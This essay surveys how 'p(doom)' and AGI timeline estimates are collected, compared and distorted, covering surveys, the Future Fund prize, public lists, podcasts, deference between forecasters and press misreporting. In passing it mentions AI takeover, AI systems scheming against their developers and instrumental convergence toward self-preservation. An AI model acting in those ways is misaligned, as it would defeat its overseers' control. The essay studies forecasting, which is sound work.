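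Aird was also reluctant to turn words into numbers. When a reader sent him a quotation in which the physicist Frank Tipler said he thought humans would be wiped out this century, Aird added it but left the figure blank. He explained that people who say "I think X will happen" don't always mean that X is more than 50% likely.

A copy of the spreadsheet, apparently made by someone less careful, has extra columns that convert estimates of total risk, from all causes, into a risk per century and average eight of them to get 18.2%. This average is not the probability of any particular event, because the eight estimates are of different outcomes. They include Rees's even odds for the survival of civilisation, the 2008 conference's 19% for human extinction by 2100 and Ord's 17% for existential catastrophe by 2120.

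Aird last updated the original in May 2023, so it lacks most of the figures that people quote today. A similar collection by AI Impacts also keeps the year, deadline and condition of each estimate. It has two rows for Ord, one with his 10% and another with a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control if someone creates an intelligence greater than ours this century. The two figures are consistent if Ord sees roughly a 50% chance that someone creates such an intelligence this century. A list with one row per person would have to drop one of them.

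### The survey of 44 researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, in the first question because of too little technical research on AI safety, and in the second because AI systems did not do what the people who deployed them intended. He did not set a deadline or mention extinction in either question.

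| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

Individual answers ranged from about 1% to 99%. Even among four staff members at Open Philanthropy, the answers to the second question were 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%. Bensinger published the respondents' comments, which show how much the answers depended on how people interpreted the questions. One person answered 50% to the second question but said the answer would be more like 15% on the question's most plausible narrow reading. Another didn't know whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still.

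Bensinger also warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied. One reader advised others not to cite the survey as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

### Reasons to post a number

By then people could post forecasts in several places where others would compare them with their own. Aird's database included a Metaculus question on whether no humans would be alive on January 1, 2100. In July 2019 the median forecast was 1% and the mean was 8%. Anyone who disagreed could enter a different number. In 2020 LessWrong users submitted probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive. Their combined median was January 2047, and the most likely date was November 2033.

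On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity", in which he said that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it increased humanity's log-odds of survival. Every doubling of the odds counts equally on this scale, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. The post gave readers a reason to estimate the chance of survival, but one commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* remembers that people in the San Francisco Bay Area already had an annoying habit of asking each other for their p(doom) before it appeared.

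The largest incentive came in September 2022 from the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), the fund published three probabilities and offered to pay for arguments that changed them.

| Question | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
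|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The announcement was much more precise than most statements of a p(doom). It gave the deadlines and the condition, and it defined AGI by how much AI would change the world if it could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The numbers were Nick Beckstead's own, and he said he would be willing to bet on either side at those odds. Readers can still misuse the numbers, for instance by multiplying 60% by 15% to get the fund's probability of catastrophe by 2100, which is wrong because the 15% assumes AGI by 2070.

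The thresholds also made it easier to win the first question's prizes by arguing for a lower probability than by arguing for a higher one. Lowering the probability from 15% to 7% divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.3, while raising it from 15% to 35% multiplies them by 3.1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the factors are 5.7 and 17.

Entrants had to convince the fund that it had been wrong, and its staff knew people might doubt that they would admit it. So they arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently and recommend extra prizes of $200,000 or more for strong arguments that the fund had not rewarded. The fund also promised smaller awards, including $50,000 for each of the three most useful analyses.

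The contest was due to close on December 23, 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote in a note added to the announcement that it was very unlikely anyone would be paid.

People had already written for the Future Fund's prize, and the posts tagged for it on the AI Alignment Forum include Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". Open Philanthropy later held a smaller contest with $225,000 for six winners, partly to encourage people to publish work they had begun for the Future Fund (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It received 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

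### Newspapers and public lists

The term "p(doom)" reached a much wider audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. In July, Australia's ABC News and the business magazine *Fast Company* ran articles about it. On December 6, Kevin Roose wrote about it in *The New York Times* under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Roose's estimate of 5–15% is now in Wikipedia's table.

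New readers could look up famous people's estimates in the *List of p(doom) values* published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The list runs from the highest estimate to the lowest, and each percentage links to its source. PauseAI says at the top that the numbers are hard to compare because people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. The entries seldom include the definition or deadline a person had in mind.

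PauseAI's list also ranks everyday dangers alongside people's p(doom) estimates. One pull in Russian roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing the player, and ten pulls have an 84% chance if the player spins the cylinder each time. These comparisons help readers imagine a probability, but they also make the estimates look as well established as the odds in Russian roulette. The list ends by inviting readers to join the campaign, whatever their own p(doom).

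Some context has disappeared as the list has changed. An earlier version, which survives as a preview of PauseAI's page, had a note that the estimate by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "Specifically means AI takeover", but the current version omits it. Bensinger's survey appears as the "Mean from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021", with no mention that he asked two questions, both about the value of the future. Pause IA's French version is titled *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"), although it includes a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and a blogger.

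Wikipedia's table is more systematic. As of late 2026, it gives figures, sources and short descriptions for 39 people, and dates for 30 of them. But fitting each person's opinion into one cell can change its meaning considerably.

| Person | What the person said | Figure in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | The risk is "big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid | <0.01% |
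| Holden Karnofsky | If transformative AI comes very soon, he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90% | 10–90% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist | 50% if someone creates superintelligence | 50% |

Karnofsky was saying which opinions he found reasonable, but the table presents this range as his own estimate. Footnotes explain all five entries, but anyone who copies only the names and percentages will lose the explanations. People who talk about AI risk but refuse to give a number also have no figure in the main column, so an average of the table would describe only those willing to give one.

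A list can also produce new figures. In March 2024 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote on X that he was "at 99.999999%" and linked to PauseAI's list. Wikipedia gives his range as 99.9% to 99.999999% and cites that post for the upper end. The chance of survival is 100,000 times higher at the lower end of that range than at the upper end, though the two figures look almost identical.

Later compilers build on these lists. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for more estimates. It also converts some risks to yearly rates to compare them with dangers such as dam failures. But it leaves out AI researchers' 10% estimate, from a fourth AI Impacts survey with 1,580 respondents, because the survey set no date, which makes a yearly rate impossible to calculate.

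### A question for every guest

Many of the newer figures come from podcasts. Liron Shapira has made "What's your P(Doom)?" a regular segment and the tagline of his show *Doom Debates*. Wikipedia cites the show for at least four entries in its table, including Buterin's 12% and the computer scientist David Duvenaud's 85%. The table also lists the 10% that Lex Fridman, another podcast host, mentioned while interviewing Sundar Pichai, the head of Google.

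On a podcast, a guest has time to explain what a number means, and the host can ask what would change it. But listeners who want to compare guests may not hear the whole conversation. An EA Forum user built a tool that searches 392 episodes of podcasts such as AXRP and *The Inside View*, and announced it in *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*. The post includes sharply different estimates, among them 90–99% from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The tool makes it easier to find the original discussion, but also to collect percentages without reading it.

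Shapira admits that the question yields little information, perhaps only one bit, as much as a yes-or-no answer, but he thinks it is worth having. If everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, he would not care whether it was 30% or 70%, but more than a third of his guests fall outside that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated AI policy with the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira thinks those answers explained most of their disagreement about policy.

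### The argument over the term

On January 1, 2024, Isaac King argued on LessWrong that people worried about AI should stop saying "p(doom)". He first objected that the term is ambiguous, so people can misunderstand each other without noticing. One reader imagined Alice and Bob, who both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI but survive. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob, who counts only extinction, says 5%, and Alice wrongly concludes that he expects humans to stay in control.

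King's second objection was that explicit probabilities put people off. Many find it strange to attach a number to a unique event, and using that number to support a claim that also sounds strange makes both easier to dismiss. He advised people to introduce the habit with harmless statements, such as "60% I'll go to the party tonight", and to tell a general audience just that AI is risky. A critic replied that this would only invite the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without talking about probabilities. On the EA Forum, another reader said that people had begun to take existential risk seriously only when advocates stressed that its probability was not tiny.

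Finally, King called the term a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a person belongs to. People concerned about AI cheer when a powerful person uses it, he wrote, and some give a high number to show they are on the right side. Their opponents can then dismiss all "doomers" when one makes a bad argument. On this view, stating any p(doom) signals that the speaker is among those who have thought seriously about AI risk. One reader answered that believing AI might kill everyone marks a person as an outsider far more than the word does. If so, changing the vocabulary would make little difference.

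*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. People may learn the vocabulary from a group that is already worried, or the arguments may worry those who learn them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not examine how estimates spread.

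In 2026 another LessWrong author called p(doom) a "dumb meme". He objected that people mistake this vague figure for a measurement, which nobody does with a vague statement like "I'm worried about AI". He preferred to ask people what had changed their minds, and gave the example of a born pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising safety technique and lowers the odds to 9 to 1. Someone who asked only for his p(doom) would hear 90%, which sounds like bad news, and would not learn that he had found evidence strong enough to divide the odds by eleven.

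The same author thought that a bare number encourages fatalism. If he told his wife they had an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she might take it as a lack of commitment and raise her own estimate to 14%, which would then worry him. Similarly, a company head who predicts that rivals won't slow down may discourage them from trying. A low number can also mislead if the person giving it is calm only because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop. Several readers thought this exaggerated the power of individuals. One said that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices, so he could estimate it much as he would any other event.

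Others defended asking for someone's p(doom) because it gets people to be frank. One reader wrote that AI safety researchers can seem cheerful in conversation while privately thinking that everyone will probably die. They and climate scientists both say "high" when asked how serious the risk is, but asking for a number usually reveals the difference, even when the researcher starts by complaining about p(doom).

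Yudkowsky does not want people to ask for a p(doom). He suggests asking instead what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. In the replies to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, readers objected that it is unclear whose policy he means, and that no policy guarantees survival. One compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

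Another commenter saw nothing wrong with asking for the probability of an AI takeover, which at least names a specific event. He said the most useful numbers in his own work were conditional, such as the risk if AI systems are scheming against their developers and the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead. He uses such figures to decide which situations to prepare for, but they would be hard to fit into a table with one row per person.

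## How forecasters adopt one another's figures

In a question-and-answer session with METR, published in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said he actually thought the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence was more than 50%. He avoids saying so because "there are other people who think it's less". He thought 10–20% was plausible after taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew, and he usually gives that figure in public.

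The first figure is his independent impression, which is what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The second is his all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions and to the chance that his own reasoning is wrong. He can hold both without contradiction, just as a doctor may suspect a rare disease and still think it unlikely after three trusted colleagues have examined the patient and disagreed.

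A rough calculation shows how much Hinton may be deferring. Suppose his independent impression is 55%, the people he knows give 5% on average, and he takes a weighted average. To reach 15%, the middle of his public range, he has to give his own reasoning only a fifth of the weight:

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

It is therefore hard to tell from the figure he gives publicly whether his own opinion has changed. 凤凰网 reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and in September 2026 thought it might come within ten years. It also reports that a month later he still put the chance of extinction in the next few decades at 10–20%. His independent impression may not have changed either, or it may have risen while he gave more weight to less worried colleagues.

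Anyone who wants to combine several people's estimates should ask for independent impressions. Suppose nine researchers say 5% and Hinton says 55%. The average of the ten is 10%. If Hinton has already lowered his estimate to account for the other nine and says 15%, the average drops to 6%, because the calculation counts their views twice.

One reader of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertain AI timelines, tries to keep forecasters from adopting one another's figures. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and explained that the estimates they share publicly lean towards their own view "to avoid deference cascades". Their median would be somewhat later if they deferred to others. They found the two views hard to separate, though, because they had formed their own by talking to many other people.

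### Why two forecasters changed their dates

Few forecasters have published enough of their old estimates to show what changed them. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland lists Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts of when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018, and his own, going back to 2021. He uses "AGI" to mean the group's TED-AI milestone, although some of the early forecasts were about other milestones.

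Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. By the end of 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, it was 2027. It stayed there until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The group moved its dates earlier again in later updates in 2026.

The oldest figures are the least reliable. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, from which Lifland guessed a median of about 2070. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the median would be about 2061. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which may not come at the same time as AGI. His median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022. The two changes before the end of 2020 account for 40 of those years, and Lifland gives no reason for them beyond the new forecasts themselves.

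Kokotajlo explained his later changes better. He moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of the argument behind the RE-Bench version of the *AI 2027* model, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. He suspected the argument had convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. In November 2025 he said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

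Lifland gives reasons for most of his own changes. The last column sorts them by type.

| Date | Lifland's median | What he says about it | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Holden Karnofsky's forecast; he discounted the views of people in AI safety | Other people's opinions |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU | New evidence |
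| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's move to an earlier date | New evidence, other people's opinions |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines" | Other people's opinions |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* timeline model gave earlier dates than he expected; AI scored well on RE-Bench | New model, new evidence |
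| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder | New model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI could slow programmers down | New model, new evidence |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | New model |

His median was still 2035 in January 2026.

The three-year change in mid-2024 is the only one Lifland attributes at least partly to the people he was spending time with. But he can't fully remember why his median moved from 2050 to 2035, which accounts for 15 of the 29 years by which it moved earlier between 2021 and April 2025. A surprising benchmark score is easier to remember than the gradual effect of many conversations, so the table probably understates how much other people influenced him.

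The types also overlap, because a new model includes its authors' judgements, and those authors influence one another. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift, for example, was partly a concession to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Both men had seen the same advances in AI in that time, but they had also worked together on a scenario for more than a year. Their agreement is good evidence for a date around 2030 only to the extent that it came from the advances rather than the collaboration.

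### Whom people say they trust

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who gave a date had worked it out themselves. Others then treated each date as a separate opinion, though all the dates might have come from about ten people. Clarke worried that the community would think it had nearly settled the question because its members kept hearing the same views. Groups whose members talked mostly to each other might also converge on a date for no good reason.

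Clarke asked people to explain how they arrived at their forecasts instead of just saying "median 2040". Someone might say, for example, that they had put their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, or that they simply trusted Cotra because she seemed to have thought about timelines the most. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same habit.

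Clarke ran a survey that month, at Kokotajlo's suggestion. It was open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. They ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could include themselves.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. The overall pattern was the same when Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

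Even this short list makes the views seem more varied than they are. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular people deferred to the popular ones. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understood the arguments as well as she did and had more practical experience with the best AI systems.

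The 91 respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent either forum. Many may also have overestimated their independence. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves and thought some might have done so because having one's own view is "cool". One reader suggested that the survey showed only whom people claim to defer to. Another admitted that hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates so often had heavily influenced even the opinions that felt like their own.

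A commenter on Clarke's request, who posts as Emrik, described how this happens. When an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may believe the reasons persuaded them when they have only used those reasons as an excuse to trust the expert. Clarke replied that this was a familiar mistake. It is hard to notice because the listener can later repeat the argument, which sounds like independent reasoning.

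### How forty opinions can be worth two

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information repeated opinions carry. Suppose n people estimate a date, the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, and someone averages the estimates. The average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from the truth. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. Shared errors do not cancel out, so if each pair of estimates has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

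| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 40 people | Effective number for 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, 40 forecasts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and another 360 add almost nothing. If each forecast date is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of 40 would typically be wrong by about 7.2 years, compared with about 1.6 years if the errors were independent.

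The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the average gives everyone equal weight. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI forecasters. Their opinions fall into groups, so a person from outside the usual groups can add much more than the formula implies. If the 40 people belong to two unrelated groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, their effective number is 3.8 instead of 1.95.

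The correlation is also between people's errors, not their answers. Forty people may agree because they have all found the right answer. Nobody can measure the errors until AGI arrives, so the 0.5 is only an illustration, and Clarke's survey gives no value for it.

Deference can also stop new evidence from reaching the group. Emrik cited laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt (1998) on information cascades, in which people reasonably copy earlier answers and nobody learns what the later people knew. Suppose forecasters announce in turn whether AGI will come before or after 2035. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three, and relies on it when the earlier answers are evenly split. If the first two both say "before", each later forecaster should say "before" too, even if their own evidence points to "after", because it is one piece of evidence against two.

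The first two forecasters are both wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next person starts afresh, so a long line of forecasters ends up agreeing on the wrong answer about one time in five. If 40 people voted on their private evidence alone, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Each forecaster in the cascade acts reasonably, but together they leave nearly all of their evidence unused.

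### Who enters the field

Opinions in a field can also be similar because of who joins it. People convinced by the case for short timelines or high risk are more likely to take a job in AI safety, or to post about it, than people who think AGI is a century away. In 2021 Lifland allowed for this by giving less weight to the short timelines he heard from people in AI and AI safety.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A thousand people study the arguments for AI risk. A hundred find them convincing and give a 30% chance of catastrophe, while the other 900 give 2%. Half of the convinced and one in fifty of the unconvinced then join the field.

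| | Convinced (30%) | Unconvinced (2%) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who studied the arguments | 100 | 900 | 4.8% |
| People who joined the field | 50 | 18 | 22.6% |

A survey of the field would give a figure almost five times as high as a survey of everyone who had studied the question, even if nobody had exaggerated or changed their mind.

Emrik gave a real example from philosophy. In one survey, about 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers. Philosophers of religion know more than other philosophers about the arguments for God's existence, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed.

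Selection also affects which arguments people hear. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller pointed out in reply to Clarke that people in AI safety may dismiss critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, or even become more confident that AGI is near because Marcus says it isn't. They may also overlook whole fields that could inform a timeline, such as intelligence research and the history of technology.

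Some readers therefore discount the field's estimates. A staff member of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, said they found the arguments of worried experts persuasive but then lowered the resulting probability to about 5%, partly because of concerns like these. The same person noted that such discounting could tempt experts to exaggerate. If readers halve every estimate, an expert who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Another user doubted that experts were doing this.

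In the same discussion on the EA Forum, a critic took it as a bad sign that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. A defender of the field replied that the rest of society pushes people harder in the other direction, because a machine uprising sounds like science fiction and is hard to take seriously. The defender added that both sides had spent years looking for arguments, so readers could judge those arguments for themselves instead of guessing at people's motives. That is good advice for readers with the time and background to follow it, but most people who defer to others do so because they lack one or the other.

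### When deferring makes sense

Expertise selects for knowledge as well as belief. People who work on AI every day know which benchmarks are misleading and where the systems still fail, and an outsider who ignores them loses that information. Suppose a newcomer's dates have no bias but are typically wrong by 20 years. An expert's dates are on average 10 years too early and vary by another 10 around that. The expert's typical error is then:

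√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 years

The newcomer would do better to adopt the expert's date than to keep their own. But averaging the dates of a hundred similar experts would remove only the random variation. The average would still be about 10 years too early, so the newcomer shouldn't take the experts' agreement as proof that the date is right.

Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter on Clarke's request, described a case in which deferring worked. In 2018 he asked more than a dozen people why they thought AI was about to pass a threshold he no longer remembers. They said that smart people they trusted thought so, and when he asked a couple of the trusted people, they traced the view to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later, but anyone who had counted the dozen answers as independent opinions would have been far too confident.

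One reader of Clarke's request distinguished between adopting someone's probability and moving towards it, and cited a formal result in which a person multiplies their own odds by the other person's. If both give a 20% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 4, the product is 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. This is reasonable if both started from even odds and then found separate evidence against catastrophe. If both based their figure on the same report, the second opinion adds no evidence and the answer should stay at 20%. The right calculation therefore depends on where each person got their number, which Clarke wanted people to publish.

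Ord recommends making a forecast that reflects the experts' disagreement instead of picking one expert to follow. He argues that a narrow forecast would assume that almost none of the many well-informed people who give different dates sees things more clearly than the forecaster does. He considers it reasonable to average three 2023 distributions from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI whose dates are much later. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

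Averaging whole distributions also helps limit the false precision that copied forecasts can create. If 39 people copy Kokotajlo's forecast, the average moves towards it but stays at least as wide as his distribution, which has an 80% range of more than 20 years. Someone who treated the 40 medians as independent measurements would wrongly conclude that the date was known almost to the year.

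## What happens to a forecast when it becomes news

Most people see a forecast only after somebody has shortened it. In three cases, from 2023, January 2026 and September 2026, readers can compare what people originally wrote with the version that reached the public.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the spring of 2023, several well-known people said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who spread the claim.

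It came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% of the people invited took part, or 738 in all. Two of the questions could have produced the "half":

- The first asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave at least 10%.
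- The second went to a random part of the sample. It asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so at least half of them were 10% or higher.

If the claim came from the second question, "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, checked the claim that spring and was not convinced by the survey. Other readers pointed to the low response rate.

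Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that everyone who completed the survey had answered questions about outcomes like extinction with two different wordings, and that all four versions gave similar results. She also thought that dropouts could hardly have biased the 2023 results, because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last one.

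The people who never started the survey are a bigger problem than the small number of answers. A random sample of 162 respondents is enough to estimate the views of all 738 to within about eight percentage points. But only 17% of the researchers invited took part. If 48% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anywhere from 8% to 91%, depending on what the others thought. Neither extreme is plausible, and the larger 2023 survey found shares of 41% to 51% on similar questions. Still, the evidence supports a claim only about the researchers who answered.

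The popular version also changed the event being forecast. Someone who expected people to live on under permanent AI rule could have answered 10% to the second question without thinking that AI would kill anyone. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 48% more carefully. It keeps the phrase "extremely bad" and attributes the figure to respondents, though it wrongly describes them as people who attended the conferences.

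In January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' effective altruist funders of influencing how it framed the questions in its 2023 survey. The survey's own experiments with wording show that framing can change the answers a great deal, though the source of the money doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

### How newspapers postponed the end of the world

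In January 2026, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The magazine *Inc.* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. Both were referring to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group had just released the AI Futures Model. The model forecasts AI milestones, not the end of humanity, and people stay in control in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

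The AI Futures Project published a list of the errors it had found.

| Error | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | *The Guardian*, *Inc.*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's date at median settings | *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Presenting a forecast with Eli Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's | *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

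*The Washington Post* also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median, so part of the delay it reported came only from the change of statistic. The two men's AGI forecasts show how much these mix-ups can matter. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in Lifland's own records.

| Comparison | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old median (2028) with his new median (December 2030) | 2.5 years |
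| The old modal year (2027) with Kokotajlo's new median | 3.5 years |
| The old modal year (2027) with Lifland's new median (January 2035) | 7.5 years |

Only the first row shows a change in one person's opinion. The newspapers correctly reported that both men now expected AGI later, but the last comparison makes Kokotajlo's revision look three times as large as it was.

A date "at median settings" comes from running the model once with every input at its median, and it can differ from the median of thousands of runs. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run at median settings gives four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, and the median of all nine is ten years.

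The group accepted that the comparison was tricky, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The model's website had stated that it showed Lifland's settings by default, but reporters evidently missed this or didn't realise that it mattered. After the articles appeared, the group made Kokotajlo's settings the default. It published a table that separates modes, medians and dates at median settings, and pointed to the paragraph about uncertainty that it had recently added to *AI 2027*. One reader suggested that it should also use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as some intelligence analysts do, so that a word like "likely" always means the same range.

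### Twenty-four hours in September

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his posts and other researchers' responses. Times in the table are US Eastern, and view counts are those Zeteo showed.

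| Time | Author | Main point | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:04 p.m. | Jacob Coxon | The people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 24.1 million |
| Tuesday, 9:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Coxon is correct; the chance is ">10% within the next decade" | 40.2 million |
| Wednesday, 12:42 a.m. | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | He doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, but the pace is "frankly terrifying" | 0.5 million |
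| Wednesday, 12:15 p.m. | Anna Wang, Anthropic | Coxon's view is common among colleagues, and there is no viable scientific plan yet | 2.0 million |
| Wednesday, 5:24 p.m. | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Researchers are scared, and this is not marketing | 1.0 million |

The news spread overnight. At 12:24 a.m. Ali (2026), a journalist, summarised Coxon's and Hubinger's posts on Substack. By 3:33 a.m. The Next Web had published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), and at 6:33 Semafor published the newsletter item *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Just after noon, Axios published Scribner's explainer on p(doom). By 3:45 p.m. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) put Coxon's view count at 104 million. Coxon appeared on CNN that night, and by Thursday Fortune (2026) reported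 more than 150 million views.

These totals almost certainly refer to the first post in Coxon's thread, since the post with the deadline had far fewer views. The first post made an accusation against two companies but gave neither a date nor a probability, so the accusation got far more views than anything resembling a forecast.

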